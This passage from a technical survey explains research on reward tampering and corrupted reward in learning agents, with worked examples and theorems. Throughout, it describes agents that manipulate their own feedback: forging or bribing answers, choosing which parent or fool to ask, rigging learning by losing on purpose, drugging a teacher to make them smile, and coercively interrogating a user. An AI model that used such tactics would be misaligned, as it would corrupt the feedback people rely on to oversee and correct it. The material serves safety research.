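This is the predictor's expected future belief for that sequence. If the policy passes the test, the term equals the present belief, C(R | past data), and the new data drop out of the formula. What remains is

V = the sum over every sequence and every R of B(sequence | policy) × C(R | past data) × R(sequence).

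Two policies that lead to the same sequences with the same probabilities therefore have the same value, regardless of how they affect the data. The proof has the same structure as that of Theorem 14, with a whole future in place of a single state.

### Two versions of the test

Theorem 28 relies on a stricter condition than the test described in the main text of the report. That test averages the predictor's future belief over all possible futures, whereas the theorem requires the equation to hold separately for every sequence of actions and observations.

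Armstrong's mixed statements show why the average isn't enough. Suppose the predictor gives the cake and death functions a probability of 0.5 each, cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the easy option, and the agent will find out which is easy before it acts. The agent could wait, then forge an answer in favour of the easy option. The predictor's expected belief would stay at 0.5, so the forgery would pass the looser test. The table compares this policy with two honest ones, assuming that an honest answer is equally likely to favour either option.

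| Policy | Value to the agent | Looser test | Condition in Theorem 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask, make the easy thing | 1.5 | pass | pass |
| Ask honestly and follow the answer | 2 | pass | fail |
| Forge an answer that favours the easy thing | 3 | pass | fail |

The stricter condition excludes the forgery, but it also excludes asking an honest question and acting on the answer. If the agent asks and then bakes a cake, the answer must have been "cake". Given those actions, the predictor's later belief is 1, while its present belief is 0.5. In general, the last formula for V uses the predictor's present belief to evaluate every sequence of actions, so a policy can meet the condition only if its value doesn't depend on what the predictor will learn. The agent may still receive new data and choose a new policy later, but it can't plan to use the data.

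Armstrong's conditional equation avoids this problem because it conditions both sides on the same fact. If a coherent agent learns that it will ask and then bake a cake, it can infer that the answer will be "cake", so its present belief given that fact is also 1. Theorem 28 conditions only the expected future belief on the fact. A usable test would have to condition on facts such as which option is easy, not on actions that depend on the answer.

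### Agents that already know the answer

Even the looser test rejects honest learning if the agent can predict what the predictor will learn. In the first version of Cake or Death, the agent knows that the answer will be "cake", while the predictor's estimate is still 0.5. Asking would raise that estimate to 1, so the test rejects an honest question just as it would a forged answer. If someone will tell the predictor the answer whatever the agent does, every policy fails. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that there may be no policy that passes when the agent perfectly foresees the predictor's belief.

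This undermines one of the main reasons for scoring plans with the updated predictor, which was to let the agent act on corrections it can foresee, such as people's disapproval of stealing. A foreseen correction is a predictable change in the predictor's belief, so it fails the test. An agent that understands people better can foresee more of their honest feedback, so it has to treat more of that feedback as corruption.

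Everitt and Hutter suggest a partial repair, which they credit to work by Armstrong, Ortega and Leike. The agent compares the belief it expects the predictor to have under a proposed policy with the one it expects under a default policy, instead of with the predictor's present belief. The table applies both versions of the condition to an agent that knows the honest answer is "cake", with asking honestly as the default policy.

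| Policy | Expected future belief in the cake function | Compared with the present belief, 0.5 | Compared with the default, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 1 | fail | pass |
| Bribe someone to answer "death" | 0 | fail | fail |
| Don't ask | 0.5 | pass | fail |

With this default, the agent has to let the predictor learn the truth. If the designers had chosen "don't ask" as the default, the comparison would again have been with 0.5, and honest asking would have failed. The repair therefore depends on the choice of default. If the default policy breaks the sensor or misleads the person giving feedback, the comparison favours policies that have the same effect. Designers still have to find one policy whose effect on the predictor they trust, though they don't have to list the forbidden forms of tampering.

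### Why a single belief always passes

The opposite problem arises when the agent has only one set of probabilities, a design mentioned earlier that Everitt and Hutter call an integrated Bayesian reward predictor. The agent's expected future belief then always equals its present one, so every policy passes the looser test.

Theorem 27 shows that this agent doesn't need the test to remove the direct incentive. When the agent sums over all the data it might receive, what remains is

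V = the sum over every sequence and every R of B(sequence, R | policy) × R(sequence).

Unlike the formula in Theorem 28, this one contains the joint probability of a sequence and the true reward function. Honest learning therefore still has value, because it lets the agent act differently depending on whether R is true. In the example with an easy and a hard option, the integrated agent values honest asking at 2 and forging an answer at only 1.5, the same as not asking, because it knows that an answer it forged is no evidence of what people want.

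The theorem compares only policies that lead to the same sequences with the same probabilities, whatever the true reward function is. Everitt and Hutter call this set-up "somewhat contrived", since an agent with better data would normally use it to act differently. They expect the integrated agent to prefer policies that produce more informative data, and these policies will often, but not always, leave the data intact.

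An agent with no reason to mislead itself can still have false beliefs. If it wrongly assumes that people answer as reliably when exhausted as when rested, it will expect exhausted people's answers to be more informative than they are, and it will give those answers too much weight when it learns from them. Both errors come from the same assumption, so its expected belief after learning still equals its present one. Corrupted rewards can also mislead the agent by changing its beliefs as genuine rewards would, unless it has decoupled reward data to compare them with.

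The corruption test lets designers keep the agent and the predictor separate, but both must still use Bayesian reasoning, which rules out a table like the one in Example 32. Everitt and Hutter don't consider either design clearly easier to build.

### Corruption that reinforces itself

The test also doesn't prevent the self-reinforcing accidents described earlier. In Example 33, one action adds a false record to the data, and this record assigns the maximum reward to taking the same action again at the next step. The record gives the agent no reason to take the action the first time. But if the agent takes it once, perhaps while exploring, it may keep doing so forever, unless the rewards that follow are much lower than those for other actions.

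The agent in this example scores its plans by the predictor's present belief, so it has no direct incentive to corrupt the data. Adding the corruption test wouldn't break the loop, for the same reason that the 2016 check wouldn't stop the robot in the shower. If the agent doesn't foresee the false record, its first attempt passes the test, and once the false record has fully shifted the predictor's belief, the test has no further change to detect.

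Warnings given in advance can help. If people have already entered a reward of 0 for the action, the agent may never try it. If they have also entered low rewards for what follows it and high rewards for the alternatives, the agent may stop after one attempt. But Everitt and Hutter point out that we can always imagine a more powerful action that overwrites enough of these warnings to start a new loop. If the predictor learns slowly, the agent would have to repeat the action several times before the loop sustained itself.

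### What became of the test

According to the first page of the 2018 report, a later paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues supersedes it. The first version of that paper, from August 2019, gives three solutions to feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the data that train its reward function. The corruption test isn't one of them. One solution is the agent described earlier that ignores future changes to its reward function. Another uses the feedback that the agent would have received under a safe policy. The third has the agent learn about a fixed reward function that its actions can't influence. Conservation of expected belief still appears in the third solution, but as a property of a Bayesian learner rather than a test that policies have to pass.

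An example from the paper shows what replaces the test. A user prefers either rocks or diamonds, and the agent can ask an expert, who tells the truth, or a fool, who always answers "rocks". The agent can collect a rock with certainty, but an attempt to collect a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time. The expert has already said "diamonds", and the agent has two actions left. Trying for a diamond twice gives an expected total reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A standard learner rewards whatever the latest answer favoured, so it asks the fool and then collects a rock, for a reward of 1.

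An agent of the third kind values the same plan at 0, because it knows that the fool's answer does not depend on the user's preference. Designers have to supply that knowledge as a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible preference and each person asked. If the likelihood function treats the fool as at least as credible as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

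The corruption test would have rejected the fool without needing this knowledge. The agent only has to foresee that the fool will say "rocks" and that this will change the predictor's belief from diamonds to rocks. However, the test would also have rejected the expert if the expert hadn't spoken yet and the agent could foresee the answer "diamonds". The later design can tell the two apart, but only if the likelihood function is right. Everitt and colleagues admit that this function may be difficult to specify, and that an error in it can make even a perfect Bayesian reasoner overconfident in the wrong reward function. They suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the likelihood function, so that people can correct it later.

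## Can learning that meets the condition still be manipulated?

An agent may be able to manipulate what it learns without shifting its expected belief, because an average can stay the same while every individual case changes. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an agent that considers two utility functions equally likely and plans to choose between them by asking people. It could build a robot that works out how people are going to answer and then rewires them to answer the opposite way. The two answers remain equally likely, so the plan satisfies conservation of expected ethics.

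In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study online learning, in which an agent learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it. They distinguish two properties of such a learning process. It is unriggable if no policy can shift its expected result, and uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can reveal what there is to learn but not change it.

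### Which parent to ask

The main example is a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child chooses between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. Banking brings reward more easily, so the banker function always gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function always gives a reward of 1. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts the function that parent names.

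Armstrong and colleagues call any such rule a learning process. It takes a complete history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and returns a probability L(R | h) for each reward function R. The definition is deliberately broad. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online essay that introduces the paper, it even covers an agent that writes a goal on the ground and then adopts whatever is written there.

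The agent judges each history by the reward function it will have learned by the end:

V = the sum over every h and R of B(h | policy) × L(R | h) × R(h).

Here B again stands for the agent's predictions. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what it believes about its parents. The table shows three possibilities.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
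|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | no |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | no | no |

In the last row, the child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother, because the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives only 1.

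### Two conditions

A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history,

the sum over every h and R of B(h | past, policy) × L(R | h) × R

is the same for every policy. The result of this sum is itself a reward function, the average of the candidates weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. In the first two rows of the table, it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function, whichever parent the child asks.

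This is conservation of expected ethics applied to whole policies. If every policy leads to the same average reward function, the agent already has that average before it finishes learning and can't expect any action to change it. The corruption test takes a learning process as given and rejects policies that would shift the average, but an unriggable process has no such policies.

For the stronger condition, let w stand for a possible world, which in this example is a pair of answers that the parents would give. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule F(R | w) links worlds to reward functions so that, for every history,

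L(R | h) = the sum over every w of B(w | h) × F(R | w).

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent learns its reward function only by learning which world it is in. Its average posterior for each world equals its prior whatever it does, so the process is also unriggable.

When the parents always agree, F assigns the function they both name. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, no choice of F works. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of the banker function while this world is still possible, so F must assign this world the banker function. If the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires F to assign this world the doctor function, and F can't assign both with certainty.

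### Losing on purpose again

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what can go wrong when a process is unriggable but influenceable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. Normally, the agent receives the reward function that favours its own side. But before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

With or without the swap, the agent has an even chance of receiving each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. If there are no draws and the agent can win 60 per cent of its games, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.6 to almost 1.

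The agent has to act before it sees the coin. If it could swap afterwards, it would know which function it was giving up and which it was getting, and the process would be riggable from that point on. Even the early swap would violate Armstrong's 2015 version of the condition, which also had to hold given every fact, because given that the coin lands heads, swapping moves the probability of the function that favours white from 1 to 0.

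In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey likens uninfluenceability to a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and unriggability to one that has no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, but it still changes the outcome for every patient.

### How close are the two conditions?

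Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a different set of worlds, with the same average reward function after every history. The agent also expects the same observations after every action under both processes, so each policy has the same value under both and the agent behaves the same way.

However, the theorem doesn't make unriggable processes safe, because the behaviour that stays the same includes any manipulation. In the chess example, we can replace the fair coin with two equally likely worlds. In one, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the functions alone and tails if it swaps them. In the other, the results are reversed. Whatever the agent does, it receives the function that favours white in the first world and the one that favours black in the second. The process is now uninfluenceable,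 but the agent still swaps the functions and loses on purpose. It can't distinguish these worlds from an ordinary coin toss, because it sees the result of either swapping or not swapping, never both.

The essay *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* treats the parents similarly, replacing the four possible worlds with two. If a child asks only one question, the chance of hearing each answer is the same in both versions.

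The construction in the paper keeps all four worlds equally likely but changes the reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the function is 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor. If they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these two cases equally likely, so its average function is

1/2 × (3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor) + 1/2 × (1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor) = banker.

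With the original payoffs, this is 10, the average of 14.5 and 5.5. The child behaves as before, but the first function now subtracts reward for success as a doctor, though neither parent asked for that.

Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child picks one parent to follow, and both answers then become visible. The theorem still holds, but the paper's construction needs 16 worlds. Twelve of them are impossible, because in them the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

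### Accepting less under every reward function

Riggable processes allow worse behaviour. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for letting users who know the password into a secret part of a forum. If the bot can also send messages, it has a reason to tell users the password and then ask them for it.

An agent may even accept a loss of reward to rig its learning. In a variant of the earlier example, the child still knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

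| Choice | Reward under the banker function | Reward under the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either function, but the child asks the mother because it compares a value of 9 under one function with a value of 1 under the other, as if the two values measured the same thing.

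An agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice (Proposition 6). Suppose one policy is certain to do better than another under every candidate function. Each function then has a threshold between the better policy's worst result and the worse policy's best result. The average of these thresholds, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each function, is the same under both policies because the process is unriggable. The better policy scores above this average and the worse one below it, so the agent chooses the better policy.

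Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable exactly when some set of different candidate reward functions, with the rest of the process unchanged, would lead the agent to make such a sacrifice. A riggable agent may still behave well, but that depends on its current reward functions, not on how it learns.

### The experiment

Armstrong and colleagues built the example as a four-by-three grid. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function. Every step subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines which function it adopts. If it visits neither, it keeps an equal mixture of the two.

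The experiment compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which uses what the mother would say whether or not it visits her. Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct and used it to calculate the true reward. They trained both agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. The table gives the values of the best policies.

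| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
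| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to visit her before it can adopt the banker function. The detour takes four extra steps, which lowers the reward by 0.4 under both functions, so this is a small example of the sacrifice in Theorem 7.

In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both. It then values the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. Under the doctor function the money is worth nothing, so its true reward is −0.1. This process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can avoid asking.

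In the third case, the learning process is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent saves two steps by visiting the father, who is closer than the mother. Half the time he disagrees with her, and the agent then collects the wrong object, for a true reward of −0.3. The shorter trip saves 0.2, but the standard agent's true reward is 2.55 lower than the counterfactual agent's.

The figure of 2.45 depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were right instead, the standard agent's true reward would be 5.2. The learning process gives both parents equal authority, so the agent has no reason other than convenience to prefer one.

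### Learning from what would have happened

The counterfactual agent's method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an example in which designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write that function itself. Doing so doesn't help if the designers instead tell it to maximise the function the envelope would have contained had they never switched the agent on.

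In general, designers choose a default policy and use it to define the fixed rule:

F(R | w) = the sum over every h of B(h | default policy, w) × L(R | h).

For each possible world, this gives the reward function that the original process would have learned under the default policy. In the chess example, if the default is not to swap, the agent's reward function always favours the side it plays, so swapping gains it nothing. In the parents example, if the default is to ask the mother and all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child still considers both reward functions equally likely after hearing the father's answer.

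Everitt and colleagues trace the idea partly to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which includes ways to make reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability. In Everitt and colleagues' example with rocks and diamonds, designers could choose a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. Once the agent has learned how the user corrects reward functions, it can predict that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

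The agent can therefore act on a correction it foresees, whereas the corruption test often prevents it from doing so. Everitt and Hutter proved in 2018 that a counterfactual reward function also removes the direct incentive to corrupt data (Theorem 29). Unlike the corruption test, this result doesn't require the reward predictor to be Bayesian.

Designers must choose a default policy that would produce useful and honest data. The agent can't obtain new kinds of guidance by asking better questions, because only the data that the default policy would have produced count towards its reward function. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge, or perhaps a random one. Simulating the additional data and training the reward predictor on them also takes more computation.

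The agent also needs a causal model that predicts how people would have responded under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues think it could learn one if the process behind people's feedback is stable and works the same way under the actual policy and the safe one. Even with a perfect model, the agent may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For instance, if people object to a harmful plan that the safe policy would never have tried, their objection may not change the agent's reward function.

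### Treating the true reward as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues call their other uninfluenceable design direct learning. The agent with this design ignored the fool's answer about rocks and diamonds because it treats feedback only as evidence about a fixed, hidden reward function. If it knows that the user's corrections are reliable, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects what the user wants.

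A direct learner may still want to influence the feedback. Everitt and colleagues show that its only reason to do so is to make the feedback more informative about the true reward function, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The feedback affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise, the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate, for example.
- The feedback reveals nothing else about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might provoke the user because the reaction would be useful to know.
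- The true reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself.

The counterfactual design has a similar guarantee under similar assumptions. But neither design rules out harm caused by an agent wanting better information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

Direct learning also has to be programmed carefully. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent will ignore its future learning if its program scores every plan by the agent's current estimate of the true reward function, instead of by what the agent would learn in each simulated future.

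Designers have to supply the likelihood function described earlier as well as a prior over reward functions. The agent can't learn the likelihood function from its own data because it never observes the true reward. Designers could derive the function by assuming that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, but feedback that the agent has corrupted may not follow this pattern. The counterfactual design avoids the problem because the agent only has to predict the feedback people would have given, which it can learn to do from the real feedback it observes.

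### What designers have to settle in advance

An AI can still learn the wrong thing through an uninfluenceable process. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process is uninfluenceable, but half the time the AI learns the opposite of what people want. A more careful AI would wait to ask until it was certain which guard was honest. That process is riggable, because the AI could avoid becoming certain or take control of the honest guard before asking. The counterfactual version of this process uses what the honest guard would have said if the AI had asked immediately.

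The reward function itself can also create an incentive for manipulation. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines an agent whose reward function always counts how often its teacher smiles. The learning process is uninfluenceable, since it gives this function a probability of 1 whatever the agent does. But the agent has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The 2016 check had the same problem with utility functions that assign high utility to a high sensor reading.

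Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to work out many details rigorously in advance. Even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the world. They add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so protection against rigging conflicts with people's ability to correct mistakes.

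Everitt and colleagues would ease this conflict by making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace it with a process that simply returns the current reward function, which they can correct directly.

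## Can an agent tell corrupted reward from true reward?

The consistency check works only if the utility belief C contains information that didn't come through the reward signal. The household robot with the faulty sensor in the shower had no such information. It fitted both C and its predictive model B to the same false readings, so the two agreed and the check didn't detect the error.

A mismatch would appear only if C drew on another source, such as a prior from the designers or the opinion of a person in another room. The 2016 design uses a few trusted states as that source. In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward, Everitt and colleagues asked how much an agent can work out from its readings alone and what extra information it needs.

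### The corrupt reward decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learner's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which turns the true reward of a state into the observed one:

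r = d(R(s)),

where R(s) is the true reward of state s, and d, which can differ from state to state, plays the same role as the delusion function in the 2016 paper. They call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it doesn't know R or d. Both stay fixed, so the agent gets the same reading every time it visits a state. The model covers accidents, software bugs and badly chosen rules as well as tampering.

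Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew R and d from the start. Because an agent doesn't know which CRMDP it is in, they use its highest regret across the CRMDPs it might face.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake in the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Two different worlds would produce these readings.

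| | True reward, shower | True reward, kitchen | Observed, shower | Observed, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor accurate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More experience doesn't help, because each possible reading has the same probability in both worlds. By Bayes' rule, the robot's beliefs about the two worlds don't change.

If the robot spends a share f of its time in the shower, it earns f per step in the first world and 1 − f in the second. The most it could earn per step in either world is 1, so it loses 1 − f in the first and f in the second. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, compared with a loss of 1 for the worst possible policy.

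Theorem 11 extends this to any number of states. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function subtracts its input from 1 before applying the original corruption. The two worlds produce the same readings, and their true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that earns more true reward in one world earns correspondingly less in the other.

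The theorem still applies when B is compared with C. If C gives the two worlds equal weight and B has learned to predict the readings, the check shows a mismatch in both rooms, whichever world is real. A prior that strongly favoured one world would settle the question, but the answer would then come from the designers' choice of prior rather than from the readings.

### Why it isn't enough to limit the corruption

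Theorem 11 allows any corruption, which is far more than most designers would expect. Everitt and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is that some states are safe and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The second is that the task is easy, meaning that the agent can reach every state, stay in any state, and find plenty of reward. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

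They then consider two Bayesian agents, one that maximises observed reward and one that maximises expected true reward, treating observed reward only as evidence. Theorem 16 shows that both can do almost as badly as possible. When n ≥ 2 states may be corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds in which both agents lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step.

Suppose there are two risky states, the shower and the kitchen, and the possible rewards are 1/2 and 1. The robot observes 1 in the shower and 1/2 in the kitchen. If it thinks accurate sensors are more likely than faulty ones, it settles in the shower. But both readings could be corrupt and the true rewards the other way round, in which case it gets 1/2 less at every step than it would in the kitchen.

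Even in a larger world, two corrupt states are enough to mislead the agent. Suppose that, among n risky states, the one where the agent has settled has the lowest possible true reward, 1/n, and the one with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. With 100 risky states, the agent earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1, even though 98 of its readings are accurate. Each accurate reading concerns only its own state, so none contradicts the two false ones.

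Treating reward as evidence therefore doesn't protect an agent that has no idea where the evidence is wrong. The 2016 agent also treats reward as evidence and avoids this result only because Everitt and Hutter assume the reward signal stays intact unless the agent deliberately corrupts it.

### Learning about a state from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns how good a state is only by visiting it, so if the reward it observes there is too high, it has no other evidence to show this. With decoupled reward data, the agent can also learn about states other than its current one. For instance, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask someone whether it should spend its day in the shower, and the shower's faulty wiring couldn't affect the answer.

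In the formal version, an agent in state s receives a pair: the name of some state s′, chosen at random, and a report of the reward in s′. If s is corrupt, any report the agent receives there may be wrong. If s isn't corrupt, all of them are right. Theorem 19 says that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if at most q states are corrupt, it can reach every state from every other, and for every state s′ at least one of these conditions holds:

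- it can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The agent can believe a report from a safe state. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among more than 2q reports. At most q of them are wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree.

Suppose the robot knows that at most one of three rooms is corrupt, but not which one. It collects these reports.

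| Where the robot is | Reward of kitchen | Reward of hall | Reward of shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is 1 and each room has three reports, which is more than 2. The majority value is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for each of the other two rooms. If the robot had only the reports from the kitchen and the shower, they would disagree and it couldn't tell which was wrong. A second report from the shower wouldn't help, because the same fault would produce the same report.

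The vote also shows that the shower is the corrupt room. Since at most one room is corrupt, the robot can now trust any report it gets in the kitchen or the hall, even a single one about a fourth room. Everitt and colleagues mention that eliminating corrupt states in this way would allow a slightly weaker condition. Two reports can also be enough if they agree, because at most one of them is wrong.

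Under the conditions of Theorem 19, the agent that maximises expected true reward no longer fails, and its average loss per step falls to zero over time (Theorem 20). The theorems don't guarantee that this happens quickly. In the proof of Theorem 19, the agent moves at random, and the proof's upper bound on the expected time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for an open five-by-five grid with five actions.

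Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, because each state's only observer is itself. Inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's actions as evidence, is a borderline case. An action mostly carries information about the states that a person could reach next, so each state may have few observers. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which the agent misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes it there, and never leaves. Stories meet the conditions more easily because people can tell them almost anywhere and about almost anything. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the lab also meet them more easily.

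All of this assumes that errors depend on where the agent is. If a supervisor wrongly believes the bathroom is clean, the robot will hear the same mistake in every room, so a vote among the reports won't reveal it. Everitt and colleagues say such errors need different assumptions.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies the idea to feedback on actions. The agent asks for approval of one action but may take another. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about, the difference between actions doesn't change. For example, if two actions deserve 0.2 and 0.7 and tampering adds 10 to both, the agent sees 10.2 and 10.7, which still differ by 0.5. The paper proves that a version of Q-learning then comes to prefer the action with the highest true feedback.

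### When an agent has the evidence but misjudges it

Theorem 19 proves that some policy can learn the true reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular system will draw the right conclusion. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models do. In its game, exactly one of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the buttons may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. As in Theorem 11, the reports are the same whether the buttons swap and the scorekeeper stays honest or the buttons stay the same and the scorekeeper starts lying.

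Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the actual result of a single round next to the scorekeeper's report. Under the rules, a scorekeeper that starts lying never stops, so this record is enough to judge the scorekeeper. Three open models released in 2024 had to give their verdict as a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often they were right.

| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
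|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no swap | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Honest, swap | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Lying, no swap | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lying, swap | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models identified almost every lying scorekeeper but often labelled honest ones as liars. The clearest case is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model when nothing had changed. It answered perfectly when the prompt stated the answer, but when it had only the record to go on, it labelled the honest scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time. The results for an honest scorekeeper after a swap are less certain, because two of the models made mistakes there even when the prompt gave the answer. The Qwen models' verdicts on honest scorekeepers also depended on which round the record covered, and Llama's on which letter stood for "honest", though neither detail was relevant.

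The models also rarely acted on a correct verdict. When asked separately which of two new buttons paid, the Qwen models usually chose the one the scorekeeper favoured, even in games where they had correctly called it a liar. Newer models, or models allowed to reason before answering, might do better on both questions. But an agent that used such verdicts to decide which rewards to trust would discard a lot of honest feedback, much as the 2016 check does when its designers choose a poor prior.

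### Choosing at random among good options

Decoupled data can be hard to get or unavailable, so Everitt and colleagues also study quantilisation, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with a reading of at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there, instead of going to the state with the highest reading. The method relies on there being many more good states than corrupt ones, and the agent doesn't try to find out which readings are false.

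Suppose there are n states, at most q of them corrupt, and rewards are as plentiful as in the easy task described above. At least (1 − δ) × n states then reach the threshold. In the worst case, the corrupt ones are all on the list and are worth 0, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − q ÷ ((1 − δ) × n)).

A higher threshold δ leaves the agent with better states to choose from but fewer of them, so it is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n). With one corrupt state (q = 1) among 1,000 (n = 1,000), this is about 0.97. Around 32 states qualify, so the agent picks the corrupt one about 3 per cent of the time. Its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step (Theorem 23), whereas both agents in Theorem 16 can lose almost everything.

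Choosing actions at random doesn't have the same effect as choosing states at random. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state and one leads to an honest state that is nearly as attractive, an agent that randomises over actions will almost always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser randomises over the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt square gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty squares gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

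| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 but got almost no true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilisers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an unlucky pick leaves the agent on the corrupt square permanently.

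The theorem's recommended threshold for this grid is 0.8, which would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 if the theorem's assumptions held. They don't, because at most four of the 25 squares have a true reward above 0.1. With one goal square, the recommended threshold gave a true reward of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for choosing between the goal and the corrupt square with equal probability.

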